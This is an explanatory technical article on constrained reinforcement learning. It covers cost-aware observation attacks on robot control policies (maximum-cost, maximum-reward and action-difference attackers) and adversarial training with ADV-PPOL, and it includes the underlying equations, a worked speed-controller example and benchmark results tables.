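# Adversarial training of constrained policies against cost-aware observation attackers

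## What are constrained policies and observation attacks?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a *policy*, by trial and error. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. Reward alone is a poor guide for a robot that can hurt someone, because a policy that occasionally crashes may still earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore also tracks a *cost*, which counts safety violations, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its cost stays at or below a fixed limit. The result is a *constrained policy*. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for research on safe exploration.

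A policy that respects its limit in a clean simulator can still break it when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who chooses the errors based on safety cost can make a nearly violation-free policy violate its limit for most of an episode. Their remedy was adversarial training, in which the policy learns from episodes under such attacks. Later researchers have had to ask whether this protects against attacks that were absent from training, and how much it reduces reward.

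### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that say where an action leads. Each step yields a reward $r$ and a cost $c \ge 0$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less than earlier ones. For a policy $\pi$, which assigns probabilities to actions in each state, the two quantities of interest are expected discounted sums over a whole run:

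$$V_r^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad V_c^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. Note the expectation. The constraint binds the average over many episodes, and a policy can satisfy it while individual episodes go well over.

One could instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train on the result. Liu and colleagues object that this requires guessing the right penalty by hand, which gets hard when the reward already includes several aims, and that the combined score is hard to interpret. If reward and cost are tracked separately, an engineer can see whether a policy is slow or dangerous.

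### PPO-Lagrangian and its critics

The standard learner here is PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL). Its base is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and clips its objective so that a single update has little to gain from shifting the action probabilities far. The Lagrangian part turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-\kappa).$$

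The weight works as an exchange rate. At $\lambda=2$, one more unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings more than two units of reward; at $\lambda=0$ the learner is plain PPO and ignores safety. Nobody knows the right rate in advance, and it differs from task to task, so the algorithm adjusts it during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule, with $\eta$ as the step size:

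$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(V_c^\pi-\kappa)\big).$$

While cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and training shifts the policy toward lower cost. Once cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy shifts back toward higher reward.

This rule reacts late because the weight accumulates past excess. The weight can stay high well after the cost has come down, and cost then swings around the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognized the rule as what control engineers call integral control. They added terms for the present excess and for how fast cost is changing, which damp the swings. Liu and colleagues train all their PPOL policies with this version.

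Neither version guarantees that the trained policy meets its cost limit. Spoor and colleagues tested both update rules and a well-chosen constant $\lambda$ on eight simulated tasks. On one of them, a navigation task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit, with average costs between 25.5 and 30.8.

The rest of this section also relies on two more learned functions. The *reward critic* $Q_r(s,a)$ predicts the discounted future reward if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The *cost critic* $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Training moves each cost prediction toward the cost just observed plus the discounted prediction for the next step, $c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$, and the reward critic is trained the same way. PPO doesn't need critics of this kind, but Liu and colleagues train them because their attacks require an estimate of which action would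 be worst. They caution that an attack's strength depends heavily on how accurate the critics are.

### The attack

An observation attack changes what the policy reads and leaves the physical world alone. At each step the attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false one, and the step then unfolds as follows:

$$\tilde{s}_t=\nu(s_t),\quad \|\tilde{s}_t-s_t\|_p\le\epsilon;\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s}_t);\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

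The last expression contains $s_t$ rather than $\tilde{s}_t$ because the environment continues from the true state, even though the policy acts on the false reading. Suppose a car is moving just under its speed limit and the false reading shows it a little slower. The policy accelerates, and the car breaks the limit.

The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, and the set of permitted readings around the true one is the *ε-ball*. The main experiments measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so with $\epsilon=0.05$ the attacker may shift all coordinates at once, each by up to 0.05, at every step. How much a shift of 0.05 matters depends on the robot. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, apply the bound in raw sensor coordinates,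 before the controller normalizes them, and point out that budgets are therefore specific to each environment.

Liu and colleagues are concerned with sensor noise and mistakes in an upstream perception system, but the same mathematics covers deliberate tampering with the sensor feed. The model is pessimistic for ordinary noise, which is not chosen to raise cost. On Car-Run, one of the benchmark tasks described below, random errors from the ε-ball raised the average cost of an undefended policy (one trained without perturbations or any smoothing) from 0.16 to about 17 per episode. Errors chosen from the same ε-ball to maximize cost raised it to 184.

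The model does not cover a shove to the robot, a worn motor or a corrupted reward signal, which researchers study as separate kinds of robustness. It also excludes a sensor that fails outright and reports nonsense, since those readings fall outside any small ball. And the ball limits the perturbation at each step separately. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, criticize earlier defenses on this point and study perturbations linked over time. They limit how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next, and let that allowance grow so that an attack can build up. The standard model already permits a slow drift that stays within the $\epsilon$-ball, but because it does not link steps, it provides no way to mark a drift as more plausible than wild jumps. It also does not cover a drift that accumulates past $\epsilon$.

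The ball also doesn't specify what the attacker knows. Liu and colleagues' strongest attackers have access to the policy's own networks and critics, whereas Fan and colleagues assume an attacker with only recordings of the controller behaving safely.

### Effectiveness and stealthiness

In ordinary reinforcement learning an attack succeeds when reward falls. For a constrained policy that measure misses the point, because a robot that an attack has merely confused into standing still earns little and harms nobody. Liu and colleagues define two measures instead. Writing $\pi\circ\nu$ for the policy as it behaves under attack, *effectiveness* is the added cost,

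$$J_E=V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-V_c^{\pi},$$

and *reward stealthiness* is the change in reward,

$$J_S=V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-V_r^{\pi}.$$

An attack counts as effective if $J_E>0$ and as stealthy if $J_S\ge 0$.

The cost-maximizing attack on Car-Run added about 184 to the episode cost. It also raised the reward from 561 to 625, because the car was now speeding. A reward-minimizing attack on the same task cut the reward to 497 and left the cost at zero.

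Stealthiness matters because a sharp fall in reward may be an operator's only early warning. Speed and distance to the goal are easy to monitor, while many safety signals show nothing until a collision happens. Liu and colleagues consider a two-sided definition, which would also treat a sudden rise in reward as suspicious, but set it aside because operators usually set a minimum for acceptable performance and would struggle to say what counts as too good. That reasoning makes sense for a delivery vehicle that arrives early, but it is less convincing where the normal range of performance is well known.

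An attack can also be "effective" without making the policy violate its constraint. For example, an attack that raises the cost from 0 to 2 meets the definition, but the policy is still safe if the limit $\kappa$ is 5. Safety fails only when the cost under attack exceeds $\kappa$.

### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, an open-source suite of simulated robots that Gronauer (2022) built to compare constrained learners. Liu and colleagues run each task with three robots. Car has four wheels and takes a target wheel speed and a steering angle. Drone is a quadrotor that takes one speed command per rotor. Ant is a four-legged walker with eight torque-controlled joints. Its body state takes 33 numbers, by far the most of the three, compared with 7 for Car.

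In **Run**, the robot earns reward for getting closer to a distant target as it travels between two boundaries that it can pass through. Each step incurs a cost of 1 if the robot is outside the boundaries and 1 if it exceeds its speed limit, for a total of 2 if it does both. Running faster earns more reward, which creates an incentive to exceed the limit.

In **Circle**, the robot earns reward for moving quickly around a circle and staying close to its circumference. The safe zone is a strip narrower than the circle, and each step outside the strip incurs a cost of 1. Tracing the full circle earns the most reward but requires leaving the strip.

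The settings Liu and colleagues chose are below, with the average reward and cost of their undefended PPOL policies when nobody attacks. The cost limit is 5 throughout.

| Task | Steps per episode | Budget ε | Clean reward | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.05 | 561 | 0.16 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.025 | 346 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 0.025 | 703 | 1.30 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 0.05 | 447 | 1.32 |
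| Drone-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 707 | 4.55 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 0.025 | 187 | 4.47 |

Car has the larger budget because Liu and colleagues found its tasks simpler and easier to train.

The theory discounts future costs, but Gronauer's benchmark compares the limit with an undiscounted sum over the episode, and Fan and colleagues also report undiscounted sums. A cost of 184 on Car-Run therefore means the car violated the constraint in nearly all of the 200 steps, if speeding is the only offense. The sum ignores how severe each violation is, so a car one centimeter outside the strip and a car ten meters outside it both add 1 per step.

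A policy can also meet the cost limit on average while exceeding it in some episodes. The undefended Drone-Circle policy has a mean cost of 4.55, just under the limit of 5, but its standard deviation is 6.58, which is possible only if some episodes exceed the limit.

Total cost depends on episode length. Gronauer's defaults for these robots are a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, so a raw cost from a study with those settings can't be compared directly with one from Liu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues note that an attack that ends the episode early, for example by crashing the robot, can lower the total cost while doing more damage, so they also report the violation rate per step.

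### Why good policies work close to the limit

A constrained policy that maximizes reward tends to use up its cost allowance. Liu and colleagues prove that the best safe policy has an expected cost $V_c^\pi$ exactly equal to the limit $\kappa$ on any task where some unsafe policy earns more reward than every safe one. Suppose the best safe policy had an expected cost below $\kappa$. Then one could toss a weighted coin before each episode to choose between it and the unsafe policy, with the weight set so that the average cost was exactly $\kappa$. This mixture would satisfy the constraint and earn more reward than the best safe policy, which is a contradiction.

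Trained policies often land near that point. With a limit of 25, the standard update rule finished with costs between 19.9 and 27.8 on all eight tasks that Spoor and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues' policies fit the pattern less well, since four of the six have clean costs far below 5. But a low cost does not imply a wide margin. A car that holds its speed just under the limit commits no violations, yet a small error in its speed reading is enough to take it over.

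## How do cost-aware attackers choose false observations?

The speed limit in the Run tasks is 1.5, according to Fan and colleagues. Picture a controller that plays safe by aiming for 1.4 and corrects its speed a little at every step, based on its speed reading $\tilde v_t$:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+k\,(1.4-\tilde v_t).$$

Here $v_t$ is the true speed, and $k$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the controller corrects. Accurate readings bring the car to 1.4, which is 0.1 below the limit. Now suppose an attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ from every reading, so that $\tilde v_t=v_t-\epsilon$. Substituting this gives

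$$v_{t+1}=v_t+k\,(1.4+\epsilon-v_t),$$

which is the same controller with a higher target. The true speed settles at $1.4+\epsilon$. At that speed the reading is exactly 1.4, so the controller has nothing left to correct, and anyone watching the speedometer sees a car holding its target perfectly.

The attack becomes harmful once $\epsilon$ exceeds the controller's margin of 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.05$ the car settles at 1.45 and breaks no rule, but with $\epsilon=0.2$ it settles at 1.6, a steady violation. The factor $k$ only affects how quickly the car approaches its final speed. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $k=0.5$, the speeds are 1.4, 1.5, 1.55 and 1.575, so the car is over the limit by the second step.

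The direction of an error matters as much as its size. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the reading slows the car to 1.2, which wastes time but hurts nobody. Random errors between −0.2 and 0.2 mostly cancel out, and with $k=0.5$ they push the car over the limit on only about 7% of steps. To do serious damage, an attacker has to know which errors lead to dangerous actions, which is obvious in this example but not with a neural network that takes 33 numbers as input.

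### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers

Liu and colleagues propose two attackers. The *maximum-cost (MC) attacker* looks for the false readings that produce the most safety cost. The *maximum-reward (MR) attacker* looks for the ones that produce the most reward, which is odd at first sight, since reward is what the policy's owner wants. Over whole episodes the two objectives are

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}=\arg\max_{\nu}V_c^{\pi\circ\nu},\qquad \nu_{\mathrm{MR}}=\arg\max_{\nu}V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}.$$

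Once the policy is fixed, finding the best attacker of each kind is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's action is the false reading. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a best attacker of each kind exists and can be deterministic, always giving the same false reading for the same true state.

Solving that problem in full would mean training a new attacker for every policy. The practical versions choose one step at a time and rely on the critics to estimate the consequences:

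$$\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],\qquad
\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big],$$

where $B_\epsilon(s)$ is the ε-ball around the true state. For each permitted false reading the attacker works out which action the policy would take, and it keeps the reading whose action scores highest on the critic. This is an approximation, because both critics predict a future in which the attack has stopped.

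In the speed example, the two attackers choose the same false reading if reward grows with speed. The lowest permitted reading makes the car accelerate the most, which increases reward and also moves the car toward a violation. On other tasks, the attackers can choose different false observations. Xu and colleagues cite MC and MR attacks as the reason that ordinary value estimates are not enough to keep a constrained policy safe.

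### Searching through the critic and the policy

When the policy and the critic are neural networks, no formula gives the maximum, so the attacker climbs toward it by *projected gradient ascent*. The search starts from the true reading, $\tilde s^{\,0}=s$, and repeats

$$\tilde s^{\,j+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{B_\epsilon(s)}\Big[\tilde s^{\,j}+\alpha\,\nabla_{\tilde s}\,Q_c\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)\Big|_{\tilde s=\tilde s^{\,j}}\Big],$$

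where $\pi(\tilde s)$ is the policy's action at the false reading and $\alpha$ is the step size. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors: how the action changes when the reading changes, and how the predicted cost changes when the action changes. Each step moves the reading in the direction that raises predicted cost. The projection then clips any coordinate that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its true value. Replacing $Q_c$ with $Q_r$ gives the MR attacker.

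For the speed controller, the first factor is negative because a higher reading means less acceleration. The second is positive because more acceleration means more predicted cost. Their product is negative, so the search lowers the reading until it reaches the edge of the ball, at $v-\epsilon$.

Liu and colleagues limit each search to 200 steps and stop early once neither the reading nor the predicted value changes much. A search takes less than 10 milliseconds, which matters because the attacker has to search again at every step of the episode.

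The appendix to their paper prints the update with a minus sign in front of the gradient. As printed, the update would search for the safest action in the MC case, and the car in the example would slow down. The sign probably comes from an earlier attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which is written in almost the same form. That attack is designed to minimize reward, so the minus sign is correct there.

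The attacker gives the critic the true state $s$ and only the policy the false state $\tilde s$, because the harm an action does depends on where the robot actually is. If the critic also received $\tilde s$, the search could find a false state that scores highly without leading the policy to a harmful action. For example, a critic that has learned that fast cars run up costs will give a high score to a speed reading of 1.6, but a controller that receives this reading will brake. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier critic-based attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, and report that the corrected version works better. Liu and colleagues add that a critic may give poor estimates for states it has not encountered in training.

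The search needs access to the policy's networks and critics. It also needs unlimited trial evaluations of the policy, as Fan and colleagues point out. A criminal with limited resources probably wouldn't have all three. The search is much better suited to developers testing their own policy, since they already do.

### Why maximizing reward breaks the limit

Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit. They prove that every tempting policy is unsafe. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\pi^*$ be the best safe policy, and suppose some policy $\pi'$ earned more reward than $\pi^*$ while keeping its cost at or below $\kappa$. Then $\pi'$ would be a safe policy with more reward than the best safe policy, which is impossible. So

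$$V_r^{\pi'}>V_r^{\pi^*}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_c^{\pi'}>\kappa.$$

A policy under attack still assigns action probabilities to each true state, though through a false observation, so it is itself a policy and the result applies to it. If an attacker raises the reward of the best safe policy, the attacked policy becomes tempting and must exceed the cost limit. The attack is also stealthy by definition, because it raises reward. The MR attacker uses neither the cost signal nor a cost critic, because only the constraint was keeping the policy from earning more reward.

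The guarantee requires the task to contain tempting policies and the perturbation budget to be large enough for reward to rise. Whether tempting policies exist depends on the cost limit. A Car-Run episode has 200 steps with a cost of at most 2 each, so with $\kappa=400$ every policy would be safe and higher reward would never indicate danger.

The third condition, that the policy under attack must be the best safe one, is the hardest to meet in practice. The speed controller fails it. With $\epsilon=0.05$, an MR attacker raises the controller's speed from 1.4 to 1.45, which increases its reward without causing a violation. This is consistent with the lemma, because a controller that aims for 1.4 isn't the best safe policy. One that aimed for exactly 1.5 would earn more, and an MR attacker with any positive $\epsilon$ would push it over the limit. Trained policies fall somewhere between these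 cases, and nobody knows the exact reward of the best safe policy on the benchmark tasks. The lemma is a good reason to expect MR attacks to work on trained policies, but experiments are needed to check whether they do.

### Attackers that ignore cost

Liu and colleagues compare MC and MR with simpler attackers under the same budget. The attacker with the weakest design, *random noise*, draws each false observation uniformly from the ε-ball.

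The *maximum-action-difference (MAD) attacker* comes from Zhang and colleagues. It picks the false reading that changes the policy's action distribution most:

$$\nu_{\mathrm{MAD}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. (Liu and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order, which makes no difference for the policies used here.) The policies are Gaussian, meaning that they output an average action and add noise of a fixed spread, and for them the divergence reduces to a squared distance between the two average actions. The search needs a random nudge to get started, since at the true reading the difference is zero and so is its gradient.

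For ordinary reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce reward by at most a constant times the largest change in the action distribution. An attacker who wants to lower reward therefore has reason to make that change large, as MAD does. MAD also needs no critic. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, it cut the reward of a standard PPO policy from 5,271 to 1,140, while an attack based on PPO's own value function did not reduce it.

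MAD may not raise safety cost, because a squared distance has no direction. In the speed example, adding $\epsilon$ to the reading and subtracting it both change the acceleration by $k\epsilon$, so MAD scores them equally. If the search ends on the side that slows the car, reward falls and the car moves further from the limit. According to Liu and colleagues, MAD can ruin a policy's performance and leave its cost near zero because the loss of reward may keep the robot out of the dangerous regions. Their project page has a Car-Circle video in which, they write, the car performs badly under MAD but stays inside the safe region.

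As a stronger baseline they built *adaptive MAD*, which leaves the reading alone unless the robot is already in a risky state. The attacker compares the predicted future cost from the current state, $V_c^\pi(s)$, with a threshold. It uses MAD's false reading if the prediction reaches the threshold and passes on the true reading if it doesn't. In the experiments, the threshold is set so that the attack occurs only in the 10% of states with the highest predicted cost. The idea is that a large change of action near the boundary is fairly likely to push the robot across it, while the same change farther away mostly wastes time. Adaptive MAD therefore uses cost to decide when to attack but still ignores it when choosing the false reading.

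The *minimum-reward attacker* is the opposite of MR and the standard attack in research that measures only reward. Liu and colleagues ran it on four tasks. On Car-Run, as already described, it slowed the car and left the cost at zero. On the other three, it reduced reward by 82 to 180 points, more than half the total on Ant-Circle, but average cost never rose above 1.2 against a limit of 5. The attack therefore poses little threat to the cost constraint, which is what matters most for a constrained policy.

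### Damage to undefended policies

The table gives the cost per episode, averaged over 50 episodes and 5 training seeds, when Liu and colleagues attacked their undefended PPOL policies. The cost limit is 5. The last column compares reward without an attack to reward under the MR attack.

| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | Adaptive MAD | MC | MR | Reward, clean → MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
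| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

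Both cost-aware attackers push every policy past its limit. The clearest example is Car-Run, where both attacks cause the near-constant speeding described earlier. The budget there is only 0.05, which the hand-written speed controller withstood. But the Car-Run attacker can shift all of the car's readings at once, and a trained network can react far more sharply to a small shift than a fixed linear rule.

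The MR attack is stealthy on four of the six tasks. On the three Run tasks and Ant-Circle, it raises reward and causes many more violations, as the temptation lemma suggests. The MC attack is nearly as stealthy on the Run tasks, since it lowers reward by less than 2% on Drone-Run and Ant-Run. On the other two tasks, the MR attack fails at its objective and an operator would notice, because it cuts reward by a third on Car-Circle and by more than four fifths on Drone-Circle. Cost still exceeds the limit on both, but the lemma can't explain this because it only covers attacks that raise reward.

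Drone-Circle is also the only task where the cost-aware attacks do less damage than MAD by this measure. Early crashes may partly explain this. Fan and colleagues attacked an undefended policy on the same task with their own method and found that, at larger budgets, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost fell even though the violation rate per step kept rising, from 0.092 to 0.264. Early crashes would also help explain the drop in reward from 707 to 122.

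MAD's effect on cost varies by task. On Car-Run, it lowers reward to 501, almost as low as the minimum-reward attack does, while cost stays near zero. On Car-Circle, it lowers reward from 447 to 181 and average cost stays just within the limit, but the standard deviation of 24 means that some episodes went far over it. On the two drone tasks, MAD raises cost to 48 and 42, so it can harm constrained policies even though average cost stayed within the limit on both car tasks.

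Liu and colleagues describe adaptive MAD as more effective than plain MAD, but in their results it does more damage on only half of the tasks. It does more on Car-Run and Car-Circle, slightly more on Ant-Circle, and less on the other three. The gap is large on Drone-Run, at 1.8 for adaptive MAD against 48.3 for plain MAD. Attacking only a tenth of the states seems to be too little on that task, if the drone would never have come near the boundary without being attacked.

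Reward can also stay high under an attacker with much less access. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator where only speeding incurs a cost, Fan and colleagues' own attack raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.9 while reward fell from 256.5 to 246.7.

### How much depends on the critics

By definition, no attacker can cause more cost than an ideal maximum-cost (MC) attacker. Yet the maximum-reward (MR) attacker causes a cost of 121 on Ant-Run, compared with 66 for the MC attacker, and 89 on Car-Circle, compared with 39. The practical MC attacker therefore causes much less cost than an ideal one would.

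A likely reason is that cost is harder to learn from than reward. The robot earns some reward at almost every step, so the reward critic's estimate changes with nearly every change of action. Cost is zero until the robot crosses a line, and a cost critic trained on a policy that rarely crosses it may be almost flat. Where the critic is flat, its gradient is close to zero and gives the search little direction.

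Liu and colleagues tested whether combining the two objectives would help. Their *mixed attacker* maximizes

$$w\cdot\mathrm{MC}+(1-w)\cdot\mathrm{MR},\qquad 0\le w\le 1,$$

where MC and MR stand for the two critic scores. On Car-Circle the undefended policy's cost was 85 with three parts MC to one part MR, 78 with equal parts and 75 with one to three. The standard deviations were between 36 and 41, so these differences mean little. On Car-Run all three mixtures gave 184. The authors found no obvious trend across weights and put this down to the critics: if the reward critic happens to be the more accurate one, more weight on reward should give the stronger attack, and the other way round. No single weight is the right one to test against, then, because the answer can change with the policy and with how well its critics were trained.

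Fan and colleagues found an extreme case on a physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle driving around an indoor track. The policy had no action-rating critic for the published MC attack to use, so they substituted one that predicts future cost from the state alone. This critic was nearly flat within the perturbation budget, and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. The vehicle left the track in 3 of 10 runs under this attack and in 5 of 5 under a version of MAD with access to the policy. The sample is small, and the MC attack was a makeshift. Zhang and colleagues had warned about this type of critic because it rates the false state, not the action that the false state triggers. Still, a developer who had tested this robot only with the MC attack would have overestimated its safety.

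### Other constrained learners

The weakness isn't peculiar to PPO-Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues attacked three other learners on Car-Run and Car-Circle:

- FOCOPS, which like PPO learns only from fresh experience, had zero clean cost on both tasks. Under MC and MR attacks its costs were between 25 and 49.
- SAC-Lagrangian, which reuses old experience and pays the policy a bonus for varied actions, reached 168 on Car-Run under MC. Raising the bonus, in the hope that more random behavior would be harder to exploit, gave no protection.
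- CVPO, which also reuses old experience but improves the policy without the usual policy gradient, went from 0.02 to 98 on Car-Circle under MC.

Which attacker causes more cost depends on the learning algorithm. MC caused more cost than MR on both tasks against SAC-Lagrangian, at all four bonus settings, and on both tasks against CVPO. MR's large lead on Ant-Run and Car-Circle is therefore specific to PPOL policies and the critics trained with them. Liu and colleagues did not measure critic accuracy directly, but these results would fit their explanation if methods that reuse old experience learn better cost critics.

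## How does adversarial training use these attackers?

For the speed controller, the defense fits on one line. Under a constant bias, a car with target speed $T$ settles at $T+\epsilon$, so it stays legal only if

$$T\le 1.5-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the highest safe target is 1.3. The car drives at 1.3 when the readings are accurate and at 1.5, the limit, when an attacker lowers them.

Nobody can work out this margin by hand for a neural network, so Liu and colleagues let training find it. They attack the policy while it learns and charge it for the violations that follow. The objective is the constrained problem from before, with the attacked policy $\pi\circ\nu$ in place of $\pi$:

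$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le\kappa.$$

On paper the constraint has to hold for every attacker $\nu$ within the budget. Training uses one attacker at a time and solves the Lagrangian version,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \ V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda\,(V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-\kappa),$$

and whether safety against one well-chosen attacker extends to all the others is a question for theory. Clean performance doesn't appear in either formula. The policy gets no credit for driving well on accurate readings, which is one source of the reward loss that comes with this defense.

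Liu and colleagues prove that the usual way of estimating long-run reward and cost still converges when a fixed attacker perturbs the policy's readings. In training, though, the attacker changes after every batch of episodes.

### The training loop

Liu and colleagues call their method ADV-PPOL, and add (MC) or (MR) for the attacker that it trains against. One round goes like this:

1. The policy runs a batch of episodes while the attacker replaces every reading. On Car-Run a batch is 40,000 steps, which makes 200 full episodes.
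2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy on this batch. The policy's input is the false reading, but the rewards and costs are the ones the robot actually incurred. The penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore follows the cost under attack.
3. The reward critic and the cost critic learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. They see the true states.
4. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ goes up by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value.
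5. The next round's attacker searches through the updated policy and critics. It has no network of its own to train.

For example, the speed controller with its old target of 1.4 settles at 1.6 under an attack with a budget of 0.2. It breaks the limit on nearly all of its 200 steps, when only 5 violations are allowed, so $\lambda$ rises until the penalty for speeding exceeds the reward. The policy cannot detect that a reading is false, but it can learn that accelerating at a reading of 1.3 leads to violations, because the true speed behind that reading is 1.5 in the attacked episodes. It stops accelerating there, and 1.3 becomes its new target.

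This only works because the policy's update uses the false reading. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) collected a Q-learning agent's experience under attack but updated its values from the true states. Q-learning estimates a value for each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. On two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, the agent did about as well under attack as one trained with standard Q-learning. One would expect this because, given enough coverage, Q-learning on true states learns the values of the clean task however the data was collected, and those values don't account for false readings.

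Most of the robustness in their experiments came from a rule that the agent applies at decision time:

$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{\bar s\in B_\epsilon(\tilde s)}Q(\bar s,a).$$

The agent considers every true state $\bar s$ that could have produced the reading and takes the action with the highest worst-case value across those states. (The full method also rules out states that don't fit the agent's history.) A speed controller with this rule would treat a reading of 1.3 as a possible 1.5 and hold back, which gives the same margin by a different method. The rule requires a search at every decision, whereas ADV-PPOL searches during training and its finished policy needs only one pass through its network. Venkatesh and colleagues used small tasks with no cost limit, so their results don't show how the two approaches would compare on the robots.

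### Why PPO needs extra critics

PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it improves the policy using only episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. This requires an estimate of how good each state is, but not of how good each action is, so Liu and colleagues add the two critics for the attacker to use.

Unlike PPO, the critics can reuse old steps. A stored step records what happened after one action in one state, and that stays true when the policy changes. Only the prediction for the rest of the episode has to follow the current policy, and it is recomputed with each training target. Liu and colleagues compute these targets with a second, slowly changing copy of each critic, because otherwise every update to a critic would also shift its target. Both techniques are standard in *off-policy* learners, which train the policy itself on stored experience.

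The critics still don account for any attack after the current step. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues point out in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) that a critic that includes continuing perturbations makes the attacker stronger, because it captures how errors build up over time. ADV-PPOL's training attacker is therefore weaker than it could be, even if its critics are perfectly accurate.

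### Why the attack starts weak

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for raising $\epsilon$ gradually. Starting with a strong attacker may keep the policy from exploring, and it makes the policy too conservative early on. In the Run tasks, for example, this could happen if nearly every attempt to drive fast ends in violations. $\lambda$ would rise sharply, and barely moving would become the best policy available. The robot would then collect little experience of driving fast within the limit.

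When $\epsilon$ increases gradually, the policy needs a small correction each round. The speed controller is safe with any target up to 1.48 at $\epsilon=0.02$ and up to 1.46 at $\epsilon=0.04$, and the limit keeps falling in this way to 1.3. The gradual increase also gives the critics time to improve. In the first rounds they have been trained on little data, and an attacker that follows their gradients is probably not much better than a random one.

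The schedule ends at the same $\epsilon$ that the tests use.

### Results against the training attacker

The table compares the average cost per episode of undefended policies and ADV-PPOL policies, both under the attacker that the ADV-PPOL policy trained with. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | MC attack: undefended | MC attack: ADV-PPOL(MC) | MR attack: undefended | MR attack: ADV-PPOL(MR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
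| Car-Run | 184.0 | 0.0 | 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 3.0 | 78.8 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 38.6 | 1.4 | 89.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 | 1.9 | 80.6 | 3.0 |

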